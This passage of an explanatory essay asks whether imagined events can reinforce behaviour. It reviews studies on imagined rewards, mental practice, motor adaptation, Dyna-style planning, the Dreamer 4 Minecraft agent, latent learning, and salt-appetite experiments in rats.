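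It is also unclear how much of this signal reflects surprise and how much reflects pleasure. Once the values have settled at 0.8 and 0.3, a pleasant event produces an error of 0.2 with Sally and 0.7 with Harry. A region that signals prediction errors should therefore respond more strongly to the pleasant event with Harry, while one that signals only pleasantness should respond equally to both. Dabas and colleagues' reported analysis relates activity to the error as a whole. Pleasant events produce higher errors than unpleasant ones with either person, so a pure pleasure signal would show some of the same correlation. *Your brain on imagination* (2025), a press release about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, explains prediction errors in terms of a puff of dopamine, but this kind of scanner measures blood oxygen and can't detect dopamine directly.

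Even if the images did cause the learning, the experimenters supplied the surprise, because a computer determined whether the event would be pleasant. Participants could not produce a nice sentence at will, just as Skinner's pigeons could not produce grain. Dabas and colleagues call the prediction error endogenous, or internally generated, because participants compare what they expect with an event they have simulated themselves. But a behaviourist could reasonably say that choosing Sally produced pleasant sentences, that pleasant sentences are mild external rewards, and that imagination only made them a little more rewarding.

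The woman, by contrast, decides what happens in the scene she imagines, so the apology will teach her something only if it turns out better than she expected. The experiment shows at most what would happen next if it did. It also didn't test new behaviour, since participants only learned which of two names to choose.

### What happened to liking

The change in liking is harder to explain as learning the rules of a game. Sally is a real acquaintance who did not wish anyone a happy birthday during the experiment. A participant who understood that the sentences came from a computer had no reason to think better of her, but liking for the high-reward people rose on average. No real encounter with Sally caused this change, though reading the sentences may have been enough to cause it without imagining the events.

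Part of the change may have come from repetition. People often come to like things more just by encountering them repeatedly, an effect known as mere exposure. Someone who chose the high-reward people on three quarters of the trials would have imagined them 72 times and the low-reward people 24 times. Exposure could help explain why the high-reward people gained more, and why the participants who chose them most often showed the largest gains.

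Exposure might also explain why liking for the low-reward people did not fall. Under the learning rule, their values drop from 0.5 towards 0.3, so if value and liking were the same thing, participants should have come to dislike them slightly. Dabas and colleagues suggest that exposure may have cancelled out the drop, and add that participants imagined these events less vividly and that many of the sentences were merely neutral. These explanations are plausible, but if exposure raised liking for the low-reward people, it presumably did the same for the high-reward people, whom participants chose more often. According to the press release, unpleasant imaginings did not make participants like anyone less. It also quotes the senior researcher, Roland Benoit, as saying, "You can paint the world black just by imagining it," which may still be true.

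An earlier experiment controls for exposure better. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked people to list 100 places and 150 people they knew. For each participant, they selected 28 places the participant felt neutral about and paired half with the people the participant liked most and half with people the participant disliked. Participants imagined meeting each person at the paired place three times, then rated the places again.

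Liking rose for both sets of places, but more for those where participants had imagined meeting someone they liked. Exposure cannot explain this difference, because participants imagined every pair equally often. Only 18 people provided usable data in this first experiment, mostly because others moved their heads too much in the scanner. Participants also knew the liked people better than the disliked people, though the difference in liking for the places remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Benoit and colleagues then ran a preregistered second experiment with 30 new participants, matched the liked and disliked people for familiarity, and found the same pattern.

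It is still unclear why places with disliked people gained at all. The experiment did not include neutral people for comparison, so Benoit and colleagues could not tell whether exposure had raised all the places or whether disliked people had reduced the gain for some.

Participants in this experiment also got less help from the experimenters. They saw only a name and a place and had to make up the meeting themselves, without reading that anything nice had happened. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that tracks how much people value things, predicted how much their liking for a place would rise. The researchers took this to mean that attitudes changed while participants were imagining, rather than later, when they reconsidered the places for the final rating. But seeing a friend's name next to the name of a place might make people like the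 place slightly more even without an imagined meeting, and this experiment lacks the same read-only control.

If imagining did cause the change, it seems to have transferred some of the participant's existing liking for her friend to the place, rather than creating a reward from nothing. She presumably liked him because of their years of good experiences together.

This suggests another explanation for the woman's change of mind. Imagining a friendly conversation may make her feel warmer towards her brother, and people are more willing to ring someone they feel warmly towards. Her brain wouldn't need to treat the imagined call as something she had done, or attribute a reward to it. This explanation has the most direct experimental support of the possible ones, but neither study measured whether people contacted the acquaintances or visited the places they had come to like.

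### Imagined pain and threat

Therapists have also used unpleasant images. In covert sensitisation, another of Cautela's techniques, a heavy drinker imagines raising a glass to his lips and then imagines vomiting. This is meant to make the drink itself disgusting, as really getting sick from it might. Crits-Christoph and Singer describe the technique as relatively successful with alcoholism and smoking.

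In ordinary fear conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly follows a harmless signal, such as a tone, with something painful, until the signal alone causes fear. If an image of pain could replace the pain, people could teach themselves new fears by imagination alone. In support of this, Dabas and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Mueller, Sperl and Panitz in which unpleasant imagery was enough to condition a new fear. Dadds, Bovbjerg and colleagues (1997), in *Imagery in human classical conditioning*, reviewed older evidence on whether images can replace physical stimuli in conditioning. They observed that many treatments for phobias and trauma rely on patients' imagery, but that researchers had given little attention to the assumption that imagery helps maintain conditioned reactions.

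A conditioned fear is a reaction to a signal, whereas punishment makes an action less frequent because of what follows it. This difference may help explain why Dougher and colleagues found no support for covert punishment in the laboratory, while covert sensitisation sometimes seems to work in the clinic. An image of vomiting may change how a drink makes someone feel even if it does not punish reaching for it.

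But once a fear exists, ordinary reinforcement can maintain it. If the woman had spent the evening imagining her brother shouting at her, she might dread seeing his name on her phone the next morning. Putting the phone away would bring real relief, even though she had only imagined the shouting, and that relief could strengthen her habit of avoiding him long after she had stopped imagining the argument.

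## Can mental rehearsal teach an action?

Mental practice means rehearsing a movement in imagination without making it. A golfer practising her putting this way imagines the stance, the swing and the ball rolling towards the hole. She does not add a separate pleasant scene, as a patient in covert reinforcement does. If her putting improves, the imagined success may have rewarded the stroke, or she may have learned in some other way.

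The standard experiment has four groups. Everyone first takes a test of, say, 20 putts. Over the next few days, one group practises putting, another only imagines it, another does some of each, and the last does neither. Then everyone takes the test again. Mental practice has helped if the people who only imagined putting improve more than those who did neither. Careful experimenters give the last group an unrelated task, so that the experimenter's attention can't explain the difference. They also give the mixed group the same total amount of practice as the groups that do only one kind.

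It is hard to tell from the opening test whether imagination can teach a movement from scratch, because the golfer has already made 20 real putts and seen where each one went. Her later rehearsals may depend on what she learned from those putts.

### How large is the effect?

Researchers usually report the effect of mental practice as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. If the standard deviation is 4 putts and mental practice raises the average score by 2, d is 0.5. In 1994, Driskell, Copper and Moran combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. According to *The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning*, they found an average d of 0.53 for mental practice and 0.78 for physical practice.

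Toth, McNeill and colleagues (2020), in *Does mental practice still enhance performance?*, repeated the analysis with 37 studies published between 1995 and 2018. Lochbaum, Stoner and colleagues (2022), in *Sport psychology and performance meta-analyses*, quote its correlation as r = 0.24, while Lochbaum and Lane (2025), in *Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses*, quote it as r = 0.13. Toth and colleagues give 0.131 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results.

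Frank, Kraeutner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning motor actions via imagery*, help to explain the discrepancy. They quote the same meta-analysis as d = 0.419 before the correction and d = 0.264 after it. For groups of equal size, the conversion is:

r = d ÷ √(d² + 4)

This gives 0.205 before the correction and 0.131 after it, so the corrected effect should be 0.13, and 0.24 matches neither value. The 2022 review gives an interval of 0.12 to 0.28 around its figure, with a midpoint of 0.20, so 0.24 may be a slip for the uncorrected value. With a d of 0.264, the average person who practised mentally would do better than about 60% of the control group, which is a real but small benefit.

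Three reviews of narrower questions found larger effects. *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance* (Reinebo, Alfonsson and colleagues, 2023) covered athletes who competed at regional or university level or higher. *Elderly may benefit more from motor imagery training in gaining muscle strength* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2023) covered healthy adults, and *Does Motor Imagery Training Improve Service Performance in Tennis Players?* (Deng, Soh and colleagues, 2024) covered players aged 9 to 18. The effect sizes below are on the same scale as d.

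| Review | Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinebo and colleagues | Imagery over no intervention, sports performance | 0.75 | 0.14 to 1.36 |
| Liu and colleagues | Imagery over no exercise, strength | 1.10 | 0.89 to 1.30 |
| Liu and colleagues | Physical training over imagery, strength | 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.62 |
| Deng and colleagues | Imagery over control, accuracy of serve | 0.99 | 0.68 to 1.30 |
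| Deng and colleagues | Imagery over control, technique of serve | 0.97 | 0.33 to 1.61 |
| Deng and colleagues | Imagery over control, speed of serve | 0.25 | −0.03 to 0.54 |
| Deng and colleagues | Imagery over control, accuracy of return | 0.04 | −0.40 to 0.48 |

The result for athletes rests on five studies of 17 to 49 people each. When Reinebo and colleagues kept only the three randomised trials, the estimate rose slightly to 0.81, but the interval now included zero (−0.14 to 1.75), so these three small trials can't establish the effect. The control groups received no intervention, so some of the benefit may have come from athletes feeling better prepared.

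The strength results are more surprising. In one of the first experiments, which Liu and colleagues describe, young adults spent four weeks either pushing the little finger sideways as hard as they could or imagining doing so. Strength rose by 30% with real pushing, 22% with imagined pushing and 3.7% with no training. Imagining a contraction shouldn't make a muscle grow, so the experimenters suggested that the brain had learned to send it a stronger signal. However, none of the 25 studies in the review met the standard of having assessors who did not know which training each person had done. This matters because an assessor's encouragement may affect how hard someone pushes.

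Deng and colleagues rate the certainty of the tennis evidence as low to very low, and five of their nine trials were not randomised. They suggest that imagery did not reliably make serves faster because speed depends on strength and technique, which imagery training does not directly target. But they also found that technique improved, and Liu and colleagues found large gains in strength. Differences between the comparison groups may explain part of this conflict. The control groups in the strength studies did no exercise, whereas young tennis players presumably keep playing whichever group they are in, which leaves less room for imagery to help.

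Confidence may matter too. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment by Guillot and colleagues in which some players imagined serving with a placebo racket, which they believed had extra benefits. These players served more accurately than those who used imagery alone.

### A toe that won't move

Tennis players can already serve, so these results are weak evidence on whether mental rehearsal can teach a new action. A better test would use a movement that people cannot make at all. Many adults, for example, cannot move the big toe sideways, away from the others, while keeping the rest of the foot still.

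Experimenters recruited 37 young adults who could not do this at all. Some practised by trying to move the toe, and others by imagining the movement. Only those who physically tried improved significantly. In a second experiment, with 40 people who could already move the toe to some extent, both mental and physical practice helped.

She can physically practise a movement she can't yet make, because trying is likely to produce small, clumsy movements of the foot, some closer to the target than others, and she can see and feel which are closer. A trainer uses this variation in shaping, and imagining the toe in the right place doesn't produce it.

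*Influence of mental practice on development of voluntary control* (Creelman, 2003) reported a seemingly opposite result. Its 35 participants were also unable to move the toe at first. They practised the movement mentally, practised it physically or, as a control, made an unrelated movement. Seven people learned the movement in each of the two practice groups, compared with only one in the control group. The important difference is that electrical stimulation of the muscle made the toe move before each of five bouts of practice. Everyone received this stimulation, including the control group, so it was not enough by itself.

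The experiments suggest that people must feel the toe movement before they can learn it by imagining it. This is plausible, but other differences between the experiments could also matter. Creelman tested people after every bout, so those in the mental practice group also made real attempts during the two-hour session. The control group took the same tests, which shows that the attempts alone were not enough, but they may have helped people who were also imagining the movement. To settle this, an experimenter would have to give the stimulation to only half of the people who practise mentally.

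Frank and colleagues offer a theory that fits both results. They think imagery mainly teaches people what an action should look and feel like, which helps them perform it only if they have already learned which movements produce those effects. In their own experiments, novices who used imagery came to organise their knowledge of a golf putt more like experts, but did not necessarily putt better. Novices may still improve a little by drawing on similar skills, as when someone who can type imagines an unfamiliar style of typing. If they are right, a beginner with no similar skills should gain nothing from imagery alone. This fits an experiment by Gomes and colleagues, cited in *Physical practice, mental practice or both* (Jiménez Díaz, Chaves Castro and colleagues, 2023), in which mental practice without previous experience did not help.

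### A new order of familiar movements

Mental rehearsal works better when each movement is familiar and only the order is new. In a typical experiment, people press keys in response to signals. Some signals follow a repeating sequence, which participants aren't told about, and others come in random order. People who have learned the sequence respond faster to the repeating signals than to the random ones.

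Frank and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Kraeutner, MacKenzie and colleagues that compared imagined and real practice at responding to signals, some of which followed a repeating sequence. People seemed to learn the sequence about as well through imagined practice, since their advantage on it over other signals was about as large as after real practice. But people who had practised physically responded faster to all the signals, including those outside the sequence.

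People who practise an action mentally also seem to rely more on what the signals are like than on the movements themselves. In a 2016 experiment by Ingram and colleagues, switching between visual and auditory signals slowed people more after mental practice than after physical practice.

To benefit from mental rehearsal, people may only need to know the order of the movements, without imagining making them. *The comparison between motor imagery and verbal rehearsal* describes a test of this with a six-step sequence of raising and lowering the left foot. For five weeks, ten people imagined performing the sequence, ten silently named the foot positions, and a control group of ten did neither. Compared with the control group, those who imagined the movements gained significantly more speed, and those who named the positions tended to gain more. The groups were too small to show that imagining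 was better than naming, but the results suggest that knowing the order provides part of the benefit.

The woman who wants to ring her brother could rehearse her first few sentences in the same way. She can already say every word, so she would only be learning which to say next.

### Reward, error or order?

Knowing the order of the steps can't be the whole explanation, because pushing a finger sideways has no steps to remember, but it probably accounts for part of the benefit on other tasks. According to Lochbaum and colleagues, a 1983 meta-analysis by Feltz and Landers found larger effects for cognitive tasks, such as sorting cards, than for motor or strength tasks.

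An imagined success might also act as a reward. A golfer pictures the ball dropping into the hole, is pleased, and becomes more likely to swing that way. However, a reward measures only how well a stroke went. If the ball misses, she cannot tell from a reward of 0 whether to aim further left or right.

An error carries more information. Miall (2024), in *Motor imagery, forward models and the cerebellum*, discusses the idea that people imagine actions using a forward model, a mechanism in the brain that predicts what a movement will look and feel like. *Learning from error predictions rather than prediction errors* argues that people can then learn by comparing that prediction with what they want, even when they get no feedback:

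predicted miss = predicted result − intended result

Suppose a green slopes so that a straight putt ends 10 cm to the right of the hole. A golfer who knows about the slope can imagine the straight putt, predict the 10 cm miss and aim further left. If she corrects half of the predicted miss with each rehearsal, it falls to 5 cm and then to 2.5 cm without her hitting a ball. If she doesn't know about the slope, she imagines the ball dropping in. Her predicted miss is 0, so rehearsal doesn't change her aim, even if she enjoys it.

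This could explain why beginners gain so little from mental rehearsal. Someone who has never moved her big toe sideways can't predict well how trying will feel, so she has no useful error to correct. But the toe experiments don't rule out reward as the explanation, because a reward also needs some movement to strengthen.

Imagining failure should distinguish between the explanations more clearly. Suppose the golfer repeatedly imagines the ball missing to the right. If imagined outcomes act as rewards, her usual stroke should lose value, and she may putt less willingly. If she learns from predicted misses, her next real putt should go further left. Her knowledge of the order of the steps should not change. A general fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because anxiety from imagining failure could also cause it.

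People make mistakes in imagined actions without being told to. Miall discusses work by Rieger and colleagues in which people reported such mistakes, though less often than in real actions. To test whether people learn from these mistakes, Miall proposes showing them a miss after each imagined reach.

In *Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation Proceeds in Absence of Movement Execution* (Pawlowsky, Thénault and Bernier, 2023), thirty people imagined reaching for a target while watching an animation in which the movement went off at an angle. Their later reaches shifted significantly, as they did after a real reach with the same misleading feedback. A general feeling of failure would not explain a shift in a particular direction. *Audiomotor prediction errors drive speech adaptation* (2026) reports that people also adapted their speech without overt movement.

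But participants saw the error on a screen rather than imagining it. This was a sensory prediction error, the difference between what someone perceives and what she predicted. In pure imagination, she perceives no result, so she has only the miss she predicted. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people predict the results of imagined movements, but it doesn't show that an imagined miss can replace a visible one.

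Imagining a movement may not be necessary for learning it. In *Passive Motor Learning*, Cain, Botschko and Joshua (2021) trained monkeys to keep their eyes still while a second target moved and then changed direction. On occasional trials when the monkeys had to follow the target, their eye movements anticipated the change. They had learned to correct a movement by watching, without making the errors themselves.

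Miall suggests checking whether imagined reaches change people's predictions of what their movements will produce, as well as their aim. Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, found that people with good visual feedback adapted their reaches almost entirely through sensory prediction errors, and that their predictions changed too. If imagined reaches also changed both aim and predictions, that would count against reward as the main explanation.

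### When the imagined movement comes first

Imagining one movement can also help someone learn another. In *Motor imagery enhances performance beyond the imagined action* (Gippert, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 60 people reached from a middle target to a final one while a robot pushed their arm off course, to one side or the other depending on the trial. People normally can't adapt to two opposite pushes that come in random order. Here, the position of a third target indicated which push was coming, though nobody noticed the connection.

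Twenty people began each trial by reaching from the third target to the middle one. Another twenty imagined this first reach, and the rest only saw the third target. All of them then made a second reach, which the robot disturbed. Those who made the first reach adapted best, those who imagined it adapted less, and those who only saw the target adapted very little. When the robot stopped pushing, the people who had imagined the first reach veered in the opposite direction, which shows that they had learned specific corrections and not just stiffened their arms.

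This result may arise because imagining a movement puts the brain into a state similar to making it, and the brain can attach a correction to that state. But the brain learned the correction from errors in real reaches. Knowledge of order is a poorer explanation, because everyone saw the same targets and nobody could say what they meant. So is reward, because people imagined an uneventful reach and no success.

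Similar experiments have had people imagine a follow-through, the movement that comes after the disturbed reach. In *Imagery of movements immediately following performance allows learning of motor skills* (2018), adaptation rose by 21.8% when people imagined the follow-through, against a non-significant 5.1% when they did not. They may not have needed a vivid image. *Motor Planning, Not Execution, Separates Motor Memories* reports that people also adapted when they only planned a follow-through, which the experimenters cancelled partway through the reach, so imagining may help because it includes planning.

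### Is it reinforcement?

Mental practice experiments usually measure how well people do something when asked, whereas reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent. A golfer could putt better after mental practice and still play no more often. A behaviourist could fairly reply that an accurate putt is itself a response, and that it has become more frequent, but then something must have followed accurate putts and strengthened them. Mental practice involves no actual putts, and little of this evidence suggests that imagined success strengthens them instead.

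Mental practice probably doesn't work mainly through reinforcement. Better predictions and knowledge of the sequence explain more of the findings, and neither requires the person to enjoy the rehearsal. Imagined success may still make someone more confident or more willing to try, which could be how it affects the woman who has been putting off her call. These experiments were not designed to measure whether people become more likely to act.

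Mental practice mostly refines movements that people can already make, at least roughly. It can also teach people to make familiar movements in a new order, which is a weaker kind of new behaviour. Creelman's experiment is the best reason to think that mental practice can sometimes do more, but an electric current had to move the toe first.

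## How can reasoning about known actions produce a new one?

In mental practice experiments, the experimenter usually decides which movements people rehearse and in what order. But people also work out new sequences for themselves, as when the woman decides to warn her brother by text before ringing him about the money. She has often texted and rung him, but she has never performed this sequence, so no reward can have strengthened it.

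### Food in the next room

A minimal example needs only two actions. An agent has learned that action A takes it from the start to a room, which was empty when it visited. Later, someone put the agent straight into the room, where it learned that action B now yields food worth 10. It has never done A and then B. With a discount of 0.9, which makes a reward worth a tenth less for each step of waiting, planning gives:

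value of A = reward for A + 0.9 × value of the best option in the room = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The agent can therefore choose A for the sake of the food before it has ever got food that way. A learner without a world model still gives A a value of 0. It has learned that B is worth 10 in the room, but has no record that A leads there. If it happens to take A again, the prediction error will be 9, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the value of A will rise to 1.8. Ten trips would bring it to about 8. This learner can eventually learn to choose A for the food too, but it needs some other reason to go to the room first.

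Now suppose the door to the room is locked half the time, and the agent happened to find it open. The true value of A is 4.5, but planning still gives 9. If another action at the start reliably earns 6, the agent will wrongly choose A. Thinking for longer won't help, because every calculation relies on the same mistaken belief about the door. The agent has to try the door, probably several times. Similarly, the woman can't use what she knows about texts to work out that her brother lost his job last week.

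### Learning from simulated steps

Planning at the moment of choice requires more computation the further ahead the agent looks, and the amount grows quickly. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion different sequences of ten steps. Dyna, an algorithm that the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, does much of this computation in advance. After each real step, the agent updates the value of what it did and records what followed. It then picks some recorded steps and applies the learning rule to them again, as if they had just happened. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018) describes this as offline planning, because the agent can do it when it has nothing to decide.

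In the example, the agent simulates taking A. Its world model predicts that A gives no reward and leads to the room, where the best option is worth 10. The prediction error is 9, so the value of A rises to 1.8, as it would after a real trip. Further simulated trips raise it to 3.24, 4.39 and 5.31. If the other action at the start is worth 5, the agent will prefer A after four simulated trips, without having moved.

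The agent gains from these trips only while the value of A does not yet reflect what the agent already knows. Once the value reaches 9, the error is zero and more simulation changes nothing.

An agent with thousands of recorded steps also needs a way to choose which to simulate. Momennejad and colleagues describe a method from 1993, prioritised sweeping, in which a surprise in one place makes the agent go back over the steps that lead there. Unexpected food in the room would therefore make it simulate A before anything else.

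### Training in imagination

In recent versions of this idea, the world model is a large neural network that generates video. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a program called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. This takes experienced human players 20 minutes on average, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not play the game itself during training.

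The agent first learned to predict the next frames of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to copy what the players did and to predict rewards. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, with the world model generating the result of each action and another part of the network estimating the reward. Training made an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. This is close to Thorndike's law of effect, but with simulated consequences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the 1970s that people select actions internally in a similar way.

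Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It found diamonds in about seven games (0.7%) and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29%. An agent that only copied human players, but started from the large pretrained model Gemma 3, made the pickaxe in 11%. Comparing Dreamer 4 with the same program before it practised in the world model is a fairer test of imagination. The practice made it more successful and faster, and helped most with the hardest items.

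The recordings included labels for events in the game, which the researchers turned into rewards of 1 or 0 for 20 tasks. Dreamer 4 learned to predict these rewards and then computed its own while practising. It generated those rewards itself, but the researchers set the standard by choosing the tasks, just as the teacher sets the rule by which the pupil marks her own spelling.

The researchers also supplied the order of the tasks through a fixed series of prompts during the test, so the program did not have to work out that diamonds require an iron pickaxe. It would have struggled to learn this from the reward for diamonds alone, because its discount factor was 0.997 per step. At 20 steps a second, that makes a reward one minute away worth about 3% of an immediate one. Training also penalised the program for straying too far from the behaviour it had copied. It probably discovered better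 ways of doing each task, but the result is weaker evidence that it put tasks together in a new order.

### When the simulation is wrong

A mistaken world model can do more damage in Dyna than in a single act of planning. If the model represents a door as always open, the agent can simulate a hundred successful trips through it for every real one. The few times it finds the door locked then have little effect on what it learns, unless it also corrects the model.

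*On the utility of dreaming* (Windridge, Svensson and Thill, 2020) shows that learning from simulated data does not necessarily help, because spurious imagined data can easily dominate what the agent learns from. It also identifies general conditions under which simulated data does help. The model can be incomplete, but learning from its simulations must not reinforce its errors.

Hafner and colleagues checked their world model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best older model they tested. After the player had placed a few blocks, the older model tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. An agent trained in that model might learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest of a house to appear, which wouldn't work in the real environment.

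Dreamer 4's model makes mistakes too. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds, and items the player is carrying sometimes turn into something else. A model that has mostly seen attempts succeed may also predict success whatever the player does, so the researchers used recordings selected for success to teach the program what to do, but not to teach the world model what happens next. The woman would have a similar problem if she remembered only the calls with her brother that went well.

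### Hidden knowledge of a maze

Long before Dyna, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that animals learn the layout of their surroundings and not just which responses are rewarded. In his best-known experiment, with Honzik in 1930, rats explored a maze once a day. Some found food at the end every day, while others found none until the eleventh day. The second group kept making many wrong turns, but the day after they first found food, they did about as well as the rats that had found it every day. Tolman called this latent learning because the rats' knowledge of the maze had not shown in their behaviour.

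The simple learning rule can't easily explain such a sudden improvement. When a rat first finds food, the rule raises only the value of its last turn. On the next run, it raises the value of the turn before that, and so on back to the entrance. A rule that credited the whole route at once would be faster, but it would also strengthen the wrong turns the rat had just taken.

However, the rats may have received some reward all along. Being lifted out of the maze could have been pleasant enough to teach them something about the way to the exit, and food may then have given them a reason to hurry. The experiment is good evidence that animals can learn more than their behaviour shows, but weaker evidence that the rats planned a route.

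### Apes, pigeons and boxes

During the First World War, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung fruit out of reach of chimpanzees on Tenerife. Some of them eventually moved a box under it and climbed up. The solution often seemed to come suddenly, and Köhler attributed it to insight. But he did not know everything the animals had learned about boxes before, so he could not tell how much of the solution was new.

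Robert Epstein and three colleagues repeated the problem in 1984 with pigeons whose training they had controlled. They taught the birds to push a small box towards a green spot, which they moved from place to place. Separately, they taught the birds to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. They also made sure the birds had stopped trying to reach the banana by jumping or flying. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot. The birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then pushed the box towards the banana, climbed on it and pecked. Birds that had learned to climb and peck but not to push towards a target did not solve the problem.

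This is the same kind of problem as the food in the next room, with pushing as action A and climbing and pecking as action B. A pigeon might solve it by predicting that the box would be useful under the banana, but Epstein thought it could do so without foresight. Having learned to push boxes towards a spot, it might push this one towards the most interesting thing in sight. Once the box was under the banana, the bird would be looking at the scene in which it had learned to climb. One test would be to add a barrier so that the bird had to push the box away from the banana first. A pigeon that plans could still succeed, while one that only pushes towards the banana should get stuck.

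Neither account relies on reward to create the new sequence. The law of effect only selects among responses that an animal already makes. Stahlman, Leising and colleagues write in *There Is Room for Conditioning in the Creative Process* that Skinner attributed new behaviour largely to chance, and that Epstein complained that Skinner took its production for granted.

Animals can discover quite a lot by chance, especially when they are rewarded for varying what they do. Stahlman and colleagues describe an experiment by Neuringer, Deiss and Olson (2000), in which rats had to discover a particular sequence of presses on two levers. Some also got food for making unusual sequences. Others got the same kind of extra food whether or not they varied their behaviour, and the rest got food only for the correct sequence. All the groups learned sequences of two or three presses equally well, but only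 the rats rewarded for variety learned a sequence of five.

There are only 32 possible sequences of five presses on two levers, so a rat that keeps varying its behaviour will soon find the right one. The number grows quickly with more actions or longer sequences, so a world model is most useful in those cases. Animals also tend to vary their behaviour more when a reward stops coming, and this may have helped Epstein's pigeons when they could no longer reach the banana.

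### A disgusting lever becomes attractive

In the example of the room, the agent remembered that the food was worth 10. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) studied rats whose memories of an outcome no longer matched what it was worth to them. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then the rat got a squirt of salt solution in its mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. The rats learned to shrink from this lever. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third by nothing.

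After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the levers appeared without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. They showed no new interest in the other two levers, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable.

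The rats must have known that the lever meant salt, and then assessed salt according to what their bodies now needed. Stored values can't explain their behaviour, because every experience with the lever had been unpleasant. Planning from remembered outcomes can't either, because if the rats remembered the salt as worth −10, a discount of 0.9 would give the lever a value of −9. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, note that in other situations animals may have to taste an outcome again before they can plan with its new value. These rats had not yet tasted salt in their new state.

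The ability to revalue salt in this way presumably evolved, since running short of salt is dangerous. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt normally reduces the activity of dopamine neurons in rats, but produces large peaks in that activity when the rats lack sodium. A reward model like Dreamer 4's, which learns only from past labels, would have kept predicting disgust unless its training had included a similar state.

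However, the rats had not planned a way to get salt. Dayan and Berridge point out that pressing the lever had never produced any, and that the metal was not salty. They classify the behaviour as Pavlovian, meaning that the cue attracted the rats whether or not approaching it did them any good. The rats already nibbled the sugar lever, so nibbling a lever was not new. But in older experiments that Dayan and Berridge also cite, rats that suddenly needed salt returned to sources of it that had not attracted them before, or worked to get it, which looks more like planning.

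### Replaying the way in

Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people do something like Dyna while they rest. Their 24 participants lay in a brain scanner and played a thief searching buildings for money. From the entrance, they went left or right into one of two rooms, then chose where to look. After the participants had learned where the money was, the researchers started them directly in the rooms. In half the games the payoffs had changed, so the other room was better. Participants then went back to the entrance and chose a direction four times, without finding out what they would have won.

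On average, they changed direction when the money had moved but not in control games where the average payoffs stayed the same. To do this, they had to combine two things they had learned at different times: which turn led to which room, and which room now paid more. Both turns were familiar, so the experiment tests for a new preference rather than a new action.

While participants were learning the new payoffs, they had three 30-second rests. The entrance picture was a face and the room pictures were scenes, or the other way round, so the researchers could look for brain activity typical of the entrance picture when nobody had seen it recently. In games where the money had moved, participants with more of this activity were more likely to change direction, with a correlation of 0.54. In control games, the correlation was −0.13.

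General alertness is unlikely to explain this, since it should also have produced a correlation for activity typical of the rooms. No significant correlation was found there. Activity typical of the entrance was also stronger in the first rest than in the last, by which time participants had got used to the new payoffs. This fits the idea from prioritised sweeping that surprise triggers replay.

Momennejad and colleagues stress that their results are correlational. With 24 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The scanner could detect that someone was probably thinking of a face, but not that she was imagining turning right and finding money. She may just have been remembering the entrance, which would keep the layout fresh and help her plan later. Earlier work by Gershman and colleagues (2014) gives better evidence that rest matters, because interfering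 with rest periods affected how well people solved similar problems. It still doesn't show whether people use the rest to update values or to remember the layout.

### Planning or simulated reward?

An agent that plans when it has to choose can behave just like one that has already reinforced the same action with simulated rewards. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something between the simulation and the choice. Suppose the agent in the example rests long enough for four simulated trips, and then hears that the food has gone:

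| How the agent values A | Before resting | After resting | Just after hearing that the food has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated reward | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Planning at the choice | 9 | 9 | 0 |

An agent that relies on simulated reward needs time to build up a preference, and more time to lose it. An agent that plans needs no rest beforehand and can change its preference immediately, but it has to think when it chooses. Hurrying people or making them count backwards while they choose should therefore affect planning more, whereas giving them a demanding task during the rest period should do more harm to learning from simulated reward. That task might also weaken their memory of the layout, so an experimenter would need to test that memory separately.

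Animals and people may well do both. Momennejad and colleagues cite brain-scanning studies in which people seemed to combine separate memories when they made a choice, and others in which they seemed to do so as soon as they received new information. In their own experiment, replay was linked to changing direction mainly in games with unpredictable payoffs. They suggest the other games may have been easy enough to solve on the spot.

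The salt experiment is also inconclusive. The rats spent the night in their new state before they showed a sudden interest in the lever, so they could in principle have replayed the lever and the salt many times before morning, giving the salt its new value each time. Their interest would then not be a fresh calculation, although it looks like one. A treatment that changed their need for salt within minutes would leave less time for replay.

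Dreamer 4 is a clearer case because its designers know how it works. It simulates possible futures only during training. When it plays the real game, it acts on what it has already learned, so simulated reward has changed its behaviour before it makes any real choice.

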